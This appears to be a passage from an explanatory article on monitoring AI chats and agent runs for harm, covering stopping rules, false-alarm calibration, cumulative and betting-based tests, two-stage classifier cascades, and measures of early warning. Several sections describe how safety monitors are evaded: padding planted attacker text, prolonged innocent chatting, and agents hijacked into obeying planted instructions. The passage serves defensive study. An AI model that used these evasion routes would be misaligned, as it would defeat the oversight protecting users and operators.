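The combined score improved on the naive one by 1% to 10%. The paper's headline result is that α-STOP improved on two earlier learned rules by 3% to 42%. Those rules were FIRMBOUND, which calculates a separate threshold for each turn, and a version of ALERT. But a plain threshold beat both rules on every dataset, as one might expect from the benchmark described above. α-STOP improved on the plain threshold by 1% to 14%.

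Part of that gain probably comes from better prediction rather than better timing, because α-STOP uses the summary of the text, which the threshold doesn't. When α-STOP was given only the combined score, the time and α, its lead over the threshold shrank to 5% or less on four datasets. On BETOLD, it fell behind, with 0.408 against the threshold's 0.511.

The table's last column shows results for a large language model that reads the conversation after every turn and estimates the chance of failure. The researchers reported the best of three late-2025 models for each dataset. Timing aside, this approach was about as accurate as α-STOP on PCS and AppWorld and more accurate on ALFWorld (97% against 94%). It also needs very few past examples, so it is easier to use for a new service. But each decision by GPT-5.2, one of the three models, cost one to three cents and took about three to four seconds.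 The small monitor ran 31 to 106 times faster at less than a thousandth of the cost, not counting its training.

Accuracy is a weak measure when failures are a minority. About two thirds of BETOLD dialogues succeed, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 67% of the time, and the naive score reached 69% at best. α-STOP also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so an operator who weighs them 10 to 1, as in the example above, would have to retrain it with a different penalty. And a failure in these datasets is not necessarily harmful. In Persuasion for Good, it means that someone refused a request for money, whereas a monitor for manipulation would need to detect something close to the opposite, such as someone being pressured into giving.

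### What late evidence implies

A better stopping rule can't make evidence appear sooner. If harmful and harmless conversations look the same until turn 15, an alarm at turn 5 can only reflect the overall rate of harm. With a rate of 5% and the penalties used earlier, raising an alarm in every conversation would give an average penalty of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for never raising one. The useful lead time then depends on the gap between the first turn that distinguishes harmful conversations and the onset of harm, which is a property of the conversations, not the monitor.

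Some early alarms may reflect differences between runs that existed from the start. The AppWorld runs came from seven language models of varying ability, so a classifier might recognise a weak model by its style in the first few steps, long before anything goes wrong. That is a legitimate reason to raise the risk estimate, but it gives a person nothing specific to correct, and the style cue may stop working when the operator switches to another model.

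A quiet start is also less reassuring when warning signs tend to appear late. Suppose 10% of conversations end in harm, three quarters of those show their first warning sign after turn 10, and harmless conversations never show one. After ten quiet turns, the risk is still 7.5/(7.5 + 90), or 7.7%. A monitor whose estimate fell toward zero over those ten turns would underestimate the remaining risk.

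When the gap before the harm is short, reducing the loss from a false alarm can help more than refining the rule. If the monitor can ask a clarifying question (a loss of 0.1) instead of calling a staff member (a loss of 1), the break-even hazard in the first example falls from 7% to 0.7%. Acting early then makes sense on much weaker evidence, provided the question prevents the harm as reliably as the staff member would.

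The timing of evidence can also shift after training. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, trained systems on artificial series whose distinguishing pattern came in the first quarter, then moved it to the last quarter. When they updated the classifier but kept the old stopping rule, the total penalty averaged 31, though it varied widely between runs. Updating both lowered it to 23. Of the systems that learned classification and timing together, one reached 19, but another reached 30, little better than keeping the old rule. An attacker could cause such a shift on purpose by chatting innocently for longer before making the first revealing request.

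## How can false alarms be kept under control?

When harm is rare, even a monitor that is seldom wrong can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are heading for harm, and that a monitor flags 76% of those and 19% of the rest, the same rates Li and colleagues' monitor had for wrong answers under pressure. It would flag 760 harmful conversations and about 190,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 250 would be correct. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% and the monitor still caught 76% of harmful conversations, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and 43% of all alarms would be correct. However, a threshold strict enough to remove so many false alarms would normally miss more harm too.

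*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. If p is the share of conversations heading for harm, known as the base rate, then

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have very low precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors for agents that obey instructions planted by an attacker in a tool's output. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, with 77% recall and a 19% false-alarm rate. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, it would raise 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, and about 15 of them would be correct. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

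Precision also depends on how closely the harmless runs resemble attacks. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of those chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard cases.

Published precision figures often come from tests that contain far more harm than real traffic does. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. *StepShield* (2026) reports 60% precision for a language model that judges agents' runs, with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-alarm rate, when 8.1% of the runs are bad. If only one run in 1,000 were bad, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give 1.7% precision. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) presents 81.5% precision as evidence that its detector of multi-turn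 attacks is ready for production. Attacks made up 5.5% of its test conversations. If they made up one in 1,000, its precision would be about 7%.

### Looking again after every turn

A monitor that checks the conversation after every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance is 1% at each turn and the turns are independent, about 39% of harmless 50-turn conversations would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Keeping that share at 1% would require a chance of about 0.02% per turn.

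Turns in a real conversation are rarely independent. For example, a chat about poisons in a detective novel may look risky throughout. If the same 1% of conversations triggered a false alarm at every turn and the rest never did, the false alarm rate per conversation would still be 1%. The true rate usually lies between this and the rate for independent turns, and it can't be calculated from the error rate per turn alone.

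Repeated statistical tests have the same problem. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) reran a test with a nominal 5% error rate after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that such a test is certain to raise a false alarm eventually if the stream never ends.

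### A threshold from harmless conversations

The operator can set the alarm threshold using whole conversations instead of single turns. To do this, the operator collects harmless conversations that were not used in training, runs the monitor on every prefix and records the highest score in each conversation. A harmless conversation triggers a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so this method accounts for checking each conversation repeatedly.

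The operator then picks the lowest threshold that few enough of these scores exceed. In *conformal risk control*, a threshold is acceptable if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit on the false-alarm rate

where n is the number of harmless conversations and k the number that exceed the threshold. The added 1 allows for the next conversation, which might exceed it too. With 999 conversations and a limit of 1%, nine may exceed the threshold. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 harmless conversations, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999.

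This guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a particular set may contain unusually few risky-looking conversations. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version that keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit with a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, only four of the 999 conversations may exceed the threshold. The smallest usable set has 299 conversations because, if 1% of harmless conversations would exceed a threshold, the chance that none of 299 does is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

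Both versions assume that future harmless conversations will resemble those in the calibration set. They don't require the score to predict harm well. A random score would meet a 1% false-alarm limit, but its recall would also be about 1%.

This step is necessary even when the probabilities are accurate. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, scaled here to 100,000 runs, 99,000 runs have a 0.5% chance of success and 1,000 have a 50% chance, and the scores match these chances exactly. An operator who flags every run with less than a 1% chance of success would flag 495 of the 995 successful runs. That is a false-alarm rate of about 50%, when the operator might expect about 1%.

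### Adding up the evidence

A threshold on the latest score can miss a conversation that is slightly suspicious at every turn. The *CUSUM*, or cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up the evidence. After each turn it computes

S = max(0, previous S + increment)

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The ideal increment is the logarithm of a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the new evidence if the conversation has turned bad, divided by its probability if the conversation is still harmless. The increment is positive when the evidence fits harm better.

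| Turn | Increment | CUSUM | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

With a threshold of 3, the CUSUM raises an alarm at turn 7. The plain sum doesn't, because the two quiet opening turns still lower its total. Resetting at zero helps catch harm that begins after a harmless start. The *SafeDream* monitor for jailbreaks also uses a CUSUM.

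The usual guarantee covers the average number of turns before a false alarm, not the share of conversations that trigger one. With exact likelihood ratios and independent turns, that average is roughly eʰ or more for a threshold of h, so a threshold of 3 gives about 20 turns and a threshold of 6.9 gives about 1,000. At a steady rate of one false alarm per 1,000 turns, about 5% of harmless 50-turn conversations would trigger one. A higher threshold also delays the alarm. If each turn after the onset adds 1 to the score on average, the alarm takes about three turns at a threshold of 3 and seven at 6.9. Four extra turns may not matter in a long agent run, but they could take up half of an eight-turn chat.

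Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured the delay between the start of a hallucination and the alarm within single answers. The test set had 2,700 texts written by language models, and human annotators had marked hallucinated (made-up) passages in 943 of them. Itkin set the detectors to average one false alarm per 100 clean tokens. A CUSUM, which adds up evidence across tokens, raised its alarm 11.5 tokens after the onset when it was based on a recurrent network. A linear classifier that scored each token separately took 31 tokens. Most of the improvement came from better scores, since a nonlinear classifier that didn't add up evidence took 18 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed its inputs followed bell-shaped distributions took about 41.

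These delays exclude the onsets that a detector missed, and the network-based CUSUM caught only 24% of onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay rose to 56–66 tokens. The false-alarm budget was also generous, since it allowed an average of more than one false alarm per clean text of about 120 tokens. Limiting false alarms to 1% of clean texts would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens.

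Itkin also calculated that no detector could average less than about 1.3 tokens of delay at the original budget. The real minimum is probably higher, because the calculation treats neighbouring tokens as independent evidence. The calculation also relies on an estimate of how the inputs are distributed before and after the onset. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), it is impractical to assume a known or simple distribution for the text that AI systems read and write.

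### Betting that a conversation will turn bad

An *e-process* can limit the false-alarm rate for a whole conversation, even if its length isn't known in advance. In its simplest form, the monitor keeps a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each new turn. It raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the limit on the false-alarm rate, so a 5% limit gives a threshold of 20.

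| Turn | Likelihood ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 21.6 |

The alarm comes at turn 5. The product of the ratios is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at every turn that the conversation is heading for harm. If the conversation is harmless, the bets are fair and the gambler gains nothing on average. By *Ville's inequality*, a gambler who starts with one dollar, makes only fair or unfavourable bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. This holds however long the game lasts, so the monitor can check after every turn. The turns don't have to be independent, as long as each ratio takes the earlier turns into account.

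The logarithm of the product is a plain sum, without the CUSUM's reset to zero. A reset would raise the product without any new evidence, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply. But without a reset, a quiet opening can delay the alarm. Ten turns with a ratio of 0.8 reduce the product to 0.107, so later evidence has to multiply it by 186 instead of 20 to trigger the alarm. The delay is shorter if the ratios account for harmful conversations often starting quietly too, because quiet turns then have ratios close to 1.

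Methods that restart the product at different turns can have a similar guarantee, but *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out that they must add weighting or divide the error limit among the restarts. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) used a simple reset and treated the 5% limit as nominal. Their monitor for faulty reasoning in maths problems at first raised an alarm in about 93% of answers. Calibration made it far more selective, but the false-alarm rate stayed above 5%.

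### When the ratios are only estimates

Nobody knows the exact likelihood ratios for a conversation or an agent's run, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them. Their method works with any program that scores each step of a run. For each step number, they train a classifier on past runs to estimate the chance of failure from the scores so far. The likelihood ratio is the current odds of failure divided by the odds at the start. If 40% of past runs failed and the estimated chance is now 80%, the ratio is (0.8/0.2)/(0.4/0.6) = 6.

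Errors in these estimates undermine Ville's guarantee, so E-valuator sets its threshold using the highest ratios in successful past runs, the same type of calibration as in the 299-conversation example above. The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | Failing runs caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no calibration | 84% | 60% |
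| Estimated ratios, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| Estimated ratios, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 78% | 31% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

Only the two methods with calibrated thresholds stayed within the limit. E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the calibrated raw score, but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms, so the table doesn't show how they would compare at the same false alarm rate.

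In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared the methods directly and found less reason to prefer the complicated one. They calibrated a single threshold on the raw score and tested it against E-valuator on maths solutions, harmful single answers and multi-turn chats in which testers tried to make a model misbehave. Every method kept to its false-alarm limit except one version of E-valuator, which used the threshold 1/α with estimated ratios. That version exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on maths solutions by a small Mistral model.

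On the maths problems, E-valuator caught more wrong solutions, but the simple threshold raised alarms earlier, about halfway through. The pattern was similar for the multi-turn chats, where recall stayed below 80% with scores from a general safety classifier. For the harmful single answers, recall was close to 100% with scores from a classifier trained on that type of data. The quality of the score made more difference than the choice of stopping rule.

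These limits are also loose when harm is rare. A monitor at a 5% limit would raise about 50,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

### What breaks the guarantees

A calibrated threshold can fail when users, tools or topics change. Abbasi and colleagues simulated a company switching to new tools by hiding the names of all familiar tools from their detectors. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Training a modified version of the second detector with some names hidden at random kept its rate between 5% and 7%. Recalibrating on the new data is another option, but it requires conversations that someone has confirmed are harmless.

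An operator can also test whether live data still resemble the calibration data. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes a test that limits the chance of ever reporting a change when there is none. Scores can also shift when the users stay the same, because a supplier has updated the model that produces them. In *Who Drifted*, Li regularly rescored a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Because the examples never changed, a lasting shift in their scores had to come from the scoring model. This check detected a silent version update in all 60 trial runs.

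A threshold calibrated on whole conversations remains valid when the turns within each conversation are dependent, because each conversation counts once. It becomes invalid if the conversations depend on each other, since 999 chats with 30 people contain less information than 999 chats with different people. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) is more sensitive to dependent turns, because it can count one suspicious phrase several times as the user repeats it. In Itkin's data, the scores of neighbouring clean tokens had a correlation of 0.94.

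People who adapt to a monitor mainly reduce its recall. The false-alarm guarantee covers only harmless conversations, so it can hold even if attackers learn to avoid every alarm. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the attackers' planted text, one detector's recall dropped from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still have worked on the agent. Only one of the eleven evaluations they reviewed tested attackers who adapt. Harmless users may also adapt, for example by rewording a blocked question in a way that looks evasive, which could raise the false-alarm rate.

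### Who bears the cost of errors

A monitor can meet a limit on its overall false-alarm rate and still flag a small group much more often than everyone else. Suppose fiction writers account for 2% of harmless conversations, and a monitor flags 30% of theirs but only 0.4% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4% = 0.99%, which meets a 1% limit, although the writers' rate is 75 times as high as everyone else's. Similarly, role-play, creative writing and legitimate discussion of AI were typical sources of false alarms in *Peak + Accumulation*. Setting a separate threshold for each group would help, but the operator would have to know who belongs to which group and have enough harmless conversations from each group.

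False alarms also take up reviewers' time. At three minutes per alarm, the 190,000 alarms in the opening example would take about 9,500 hours to read. If reviewers had time for only 2,000 alarms, picked at random, they would find about eight of the 760 harmful conversations that were flagged. The monitor's recall would still be 76%, but people would act on less than 1% of all harmful conversations. Reviewers should find more if they read the highest-scoring alarms first, as long as the scores still separate harmful from harmless conversations well among those flagged.

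The monitor also misses 240 harmful conversations, and the people hurt may be users or others who never took part in the chat. Wrongly flagged users can complain, but the operator may never learn of a miss, so an operator who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will tend to allow more misses. Schirmer and colleagues show that the same calibration can limit misses instead if the calibration set is made up of harmful conversations. But a 1% limit on misses requires at least 99 harmful examples. The resulting threshold may also produce too many false alarms, and reducing both errors at once requires a better score.

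### A cheap monitor followed by a costlier check

Many operators can't afford to run their best classifier on every message, but they can run a cheaper monitor on everything and send only suspicious conversations to a more accurate check. In an invented example, the monitor flags 95% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. The more accurate check then flags 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 2% of the harmless ones.

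| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the cheap monitor | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by both | 855 | 999 | 46% |

Combining a monitor that uses little compute with a second check that uses more gives 85.5% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The second check runs on only about 5% of the traffic. The first monitor can tolerate more false alarms because its alarms trigger the second check, not a refusal.

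Anthropic uses this design to block requests for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. In a month-long silent trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a language-model classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate per query was probably lower. But the rate per conversation could be higher, since 50 independent queries at 0.05% each would give a 2.5% chance of at least one flag.

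*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar system at Google that uses two thresholds to select which cases go to a larger model. According to *Exstill* (2026), about 8% of traffic goes to that model, and the combined system is more accurate than the larger model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

The invented example assumes that the second check, which uses more compute, flags only 2% of the harmless conversations that the first monitor wrongly flagged. If both react to the same innocent cues, such as murder plots in fiction, the second check might flag 40% of them, producing about 20,000 false alarms instead of 999. Combining classifiers that make different mistakes therefore helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers did with each other, and that averaging the probe's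 score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone.

The operator also needs to calibrate the two stages together. *Escalate or Close* (2026) did this for web requests, setting the combined system to flag 5% of harmless calibration traffic. On new harmless traffic, the system flagged 4.2% to 5.5%. A weak first-stage monitor can make the system miss attacks that the second stage would catch. In the same study, the second-stage model alone flagged 99% of one unfamiliar type of attack. With a simple text model passing on only the most suspicious 20% of traffic, the combined system flagged 19% of those attacks, and with a stronger text model it flagged 79%.

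## How can one tell an early warning from a late detection?

A monitor can stay within its false-alarm limit, catch every harmful conversation and still prevent nothing if its alarms come after the harm. Suppose three monitors score conversations like the one about the blender, in which the forbidden refund goes through at turn 8. Each raises an alarm when its score passes 0.5, and none scores a harmless conversation above 0.4.

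| Monitor | Turns 1–2 | Turns 3–6 | Turn 7 | Turn 8 | Turns 9–10 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 turns |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 turn |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 turn |

Each monitor's score peaks at 0.9 in every harmful conversation and at 0.4 or less in every harmless one. The usual method compares these peaks, so it gives all three monitors an AUROC of 1, a recall of 100% and no false alarms, even though C raises its alarm only after the money is gone.

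### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri and colleagues designed a protocol called PREWARN to tell such monitors apart. It works for any failure with a marked onset and has three steps:

1. Choose an error limit, such as alarms in at most 5% of harmless cases, and find the lowest threshold that meets it on validation data, which are separate from the test data.
2. Run the monitor on the test data with that threshold.
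3. Compare the alarms with the onset of each failure.

The third step produces several figures. The *early-warning rate* is the share of failures caught by the monitor in which the first alarm comes before the onset. *Warning coverage* is the share of tokens the monitor flags in a window just before the onset, here 256 tokens long.

The researchers applied the protocol to repetition loops in three open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model wrote ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts. In the main test set, 3% to 9% of the responses ended in a loop. The monitors were probes that scored every token using the model's internal activity. They were trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop began.

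A probe can read any of the model's layers, or successive stages of processing. On Apertus, AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but warning coverage was seven times as high at the best layer as at the worst. The researchers also ranked 27 versions of the probe on validation data, once by AUROC and once by warning coverage, and compared each ranking with the ranking by warning coverage on test data. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.33 for AUROC and 0.94 for warning coverage. One would expect warning coverage to predict itself better than AUROC does, but 0.33 is low enough to make AUROC a poor substitute.

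An artificial test showed that the timing of alarms can change greatly without changing the AUROC. When the researchers shuffled the scores within each response, the highest score and the AUROC stayed the same, but about 95% of first alarms came before the onset. When they erased every score except the highest, the AUROC again stayed the same, but the early-warning rate fell to 1–2%.

A monitor can also have a high AUROC but fail at every threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey an attacker's planted instructions. Its AUROC was 0.92, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

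The probes' success varied from model to model. The table gives results for the simpler type of probe, which reads the model's activity without requiring extra computation from it.

| Model | Loops in the test | Early-warning rate | Same rate for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 116 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Llama | 284 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before onset |
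| Mistral | 315 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after onset |

Across all the reported probes, including a more resource-intensive type, the median alarm came 137 to 232 tokens early on Apertus and Llama and 44 to 108 tokens late on Mistral. The probes caught at least 99% of the loops on all three models, so measuring recall alone would have missed this difference in timing. On two kinds of prompt absent from the training data, the simpler probe's early-warning rate fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral.

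The point about AUROC is arithmetic, so it applies to harmful conversations as well as loops. The lead times measured for loops don't apply to harmful conversations. A model falls into a loop by itself, within one response, so its internal activity may already contain signs of the loop. Harm in a conversation can depend on a message that the user has not written yet. An attacker may also try to hide an escalating request, whereas nobody was trying to hide the loops from the probes. Manipulation also lacks the clear starting point that a loop has.

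### Alarms that only look early

Average lead time is misleading if it covers only the cases that a monitor catches. Suppose one monitor catches 10 of 100 harmful conversations, each six turns early. A second monitor catches the same 10 six turns early and another 70 one turn early. The second is clearly better, but its average lead time is 1.6 turns, compared with 6 for the first. Reporting the share of all harmful conversations with an alarm at least one turn before the onset avoids this problem because it counts misses. That share is 10% for the first monitor and 80% for the second.

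Random alarms can also look like good predictions. If a conversation lasts ten turns and the harm comes at turn 8, an alarm at a random turn has a 70% chance of coming before it. De Negri and colleagues therefore compare each monitor with random alarms at the same false-alarm limit, as in the table above. They also tried six simple rules that use only the response's length, its text or the model's confidence, and none warned much more often than random alarms. A second check is whether flags become more frequent as the onset approaches. The simpler probe on Apertus flagged 19% of tokens in the warning window and 6% of those before it. On Mistral it flagged 3% and 5%, so there was no sign that it detected the approaching loop.

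A monitor that raises more alarms also tends to raise them earlier. Tran and colleagues compared 13 models that forecast personal attacks in online arguments. The model with the longest average warning, 4.7 comments, also had the highest false-alarm rate, 56%. The most accurate model had an average warning of 3.9 comments and a false-alarm rate of 34%. The researchers set each model's alarm threshold to maximize accuracy, so the false-alarm rates differed and the lead times can't be compared fairly. A fair comparison would set the thresholds so that every model had the same false-alarm rate.

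A predictor can also score well just by tracking length. In De Negri and colleagues' data, every loop ran to the token limit, so a rule that flagged only the last permitted token had the highest AUROC on two of the three models, although it could never give an early warning. Even random scores had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because a longer response has more chances to get a high score. A study can control for this by testing a rule that uses only the turn number, and by comparing harmful and harmless conversations at the same turn.

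The same question arises when detecting depression in people. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, built a program to do this from Reddit posts and found that depressed users had written about 2.6 times as much as the others at every stage. The program uses word count as an input, but writing a lot may be a real sign of depression or may reflect how the organisers found the users. Only a test of word count alone would show how much of the program's success depends on it.

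Topic can produce the most impressive lead times of all. If the harmful conversations in a test are about explosives and the harmless ones about recipes, a monitor that recognises the topic can raise every alarm at turn 1. In use, it would flag chemistry students. One control is to pair each harmful trajectory with a harmless one that starts in a similar way, as *PreAct-Bench* does. Another, which *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* recommends, is to give a simple text classifier the same prefixes and see whether the monitor does any better. Versions of the same task must also stay on one side of the split between training and test data. (Agents have a related problem, since hard tasks fail more often and a monitor may only be recognising a hard task.)

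*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a contest in which the users in the comparison group were already at some risk, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. Programs had to recognise when a user crossed a critical level, and most did poorly on measures of early detection. The paper suggests that the harder task may partly explain these results.

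### The precedent of sepsis alarms

An alarm can come before the recorded event but after people already suspect it. Hospitals have this problem with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because doctors often suspect and treat it before the patient meets the formal criteria. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied a widely used model from the software company Epic that scores each patient every 20 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of the 77,582 hospital stays in their data. In 85% of those cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria.

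| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model had no predictive value until the staff had acted, probably partly because it uses antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. But some of the drop has other causes, such as having less information about a patient early in a stay. The performance of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. In addition, the patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours and so had more time to reach a high score by chance.

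Unequal periods can also make a model look better than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 stays. They first used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score over the whole stay, which gave an AUROC of 0.86. This method ignores false alarms that sepsis patients triggered earlier, and half of the other patients left within five hours, before many false alarms could occur. When the researchers instead tested, at every hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every correct one.

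*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports better results for the second version across four hospital systems. The model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when measured against the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. The median lead time was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, counting only the cases the model caught.

A chat monitor can have the same flaw as the first Epic model. Suppose the shop's chatbot passes the customer to a staff member at turn 6, the handover message triggers the monitor's alarm at turn 7, and the staff member wrongly grants the refund at turn 8. The lead time is one turn, but the alarm adds no information beyond the chatbot's handover. A study should therefore record when a person or another safeguard first reacted, and report separately how many alarms came before that reaction.

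### Scores that reward timeliness

Some measures combine errors and delay in one number. The best known is the *early risk detection error* (ERDE), from the eRisk tests, in which programs read people's posts in order and decide when to raise an alarm. In the version called ERDE50, each user adds one of these penalties, and the score is the average:

- 1 for a depressed user whom the program misses
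- about 0.13 for a false alarm
- 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k−50)) for a correct alarm after k posts or rounds
- 0 for a user without depression who triggers no alarm.

The third penalty works almost like a deadline. It is below 0.01 for an alarm at post 45, 0.5 at post 50 and above 0.99 at post 55, so an alarm at post 7 has practically the same penalty as one at post 40. According to *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019), the penalty for a false alarm was based on the share of depressed users in the test set, not on an estimate of the damage a false alarm does.

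Good scores also look better than they are, because most users are not depressed. In Chiu's 2025 training data, 102 of 909 users were depressed, so a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 0.112. Chiu's five programs scored 0.07 to 0.09 on the 2026 test.

Another eRisk measure, latency-weighted F1, multiplies F1 by a speed factor based on the median delay among the users the program correctly flagged. The factor falls only slightly as the delay grows. Chiu's programs with median alarms at rounds 8 and 14 had factors of 0.97 and 0.95.

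Neither measure can distinguish a warning from a detection, because both count delay from the start of the trajectory instead of back from the onset of harm. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions at turn 3, an alarm at turn 10 receives almost no delay penalty under ERDE50.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A time-dependent Brier score avoids that problem. The researcher picks a turn, say turn 4, keeps only the conversations that are still harmless at that point, and compares each forecast for the next three turns with what happened. Conversations in which the harm has already occurred drop out, so late detection earns nothing. If 20% of the remaining conversations turn harmful in those three turns, forecasting 20% for all of them gives a score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A monitor that also scores 0.16 after turn 4 has not improved on the average, however well it does after turn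 7. (Conversations that end within the three turns need the weighting for censored data described earlier.)

*From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) recommends reporting such scores, along with AUROC and calibration, at each point when doctors make decisions. Performance can change a lot over time. In *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts students' results from their activity on a learning platform, the best AUROC rose from 0.72 after seven days to 0.86 after 56 days.

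Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a single score for all the forecasts in an agent's run, the Trajectory Proper Score. After each step t, the agent or monitor gives a probability F that the task will eventually succeed, and the total is

score = Σ w(t) × S(F(t), outcome)

S can be the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. The weights w(t) add up to 1, and the standard version gives earlier steps more weight. In a four-step run, its weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

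Suppose two monitors forecast whether a run will succeed, and it fails. The first gave success probabilities of 50%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and the second gave 90%, 90%, 90% and 10%. Both ended at 10%, which was also their lowest forecast, so a measure based on only the last or lowest forecast would rate them equally. The Trajectory Proper Score, where higher is better, is −0.49 for the first and −2.08 for the second.

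The score is *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score only by giving the true probability at every step. This is because the logarithmic score is strictly proper for a single forecast, and adding such scores with fixed positive weights preserves the property. Unlike ERDE, the score therefore gives forecasters no incentive to raise the alarm before there is evidence.

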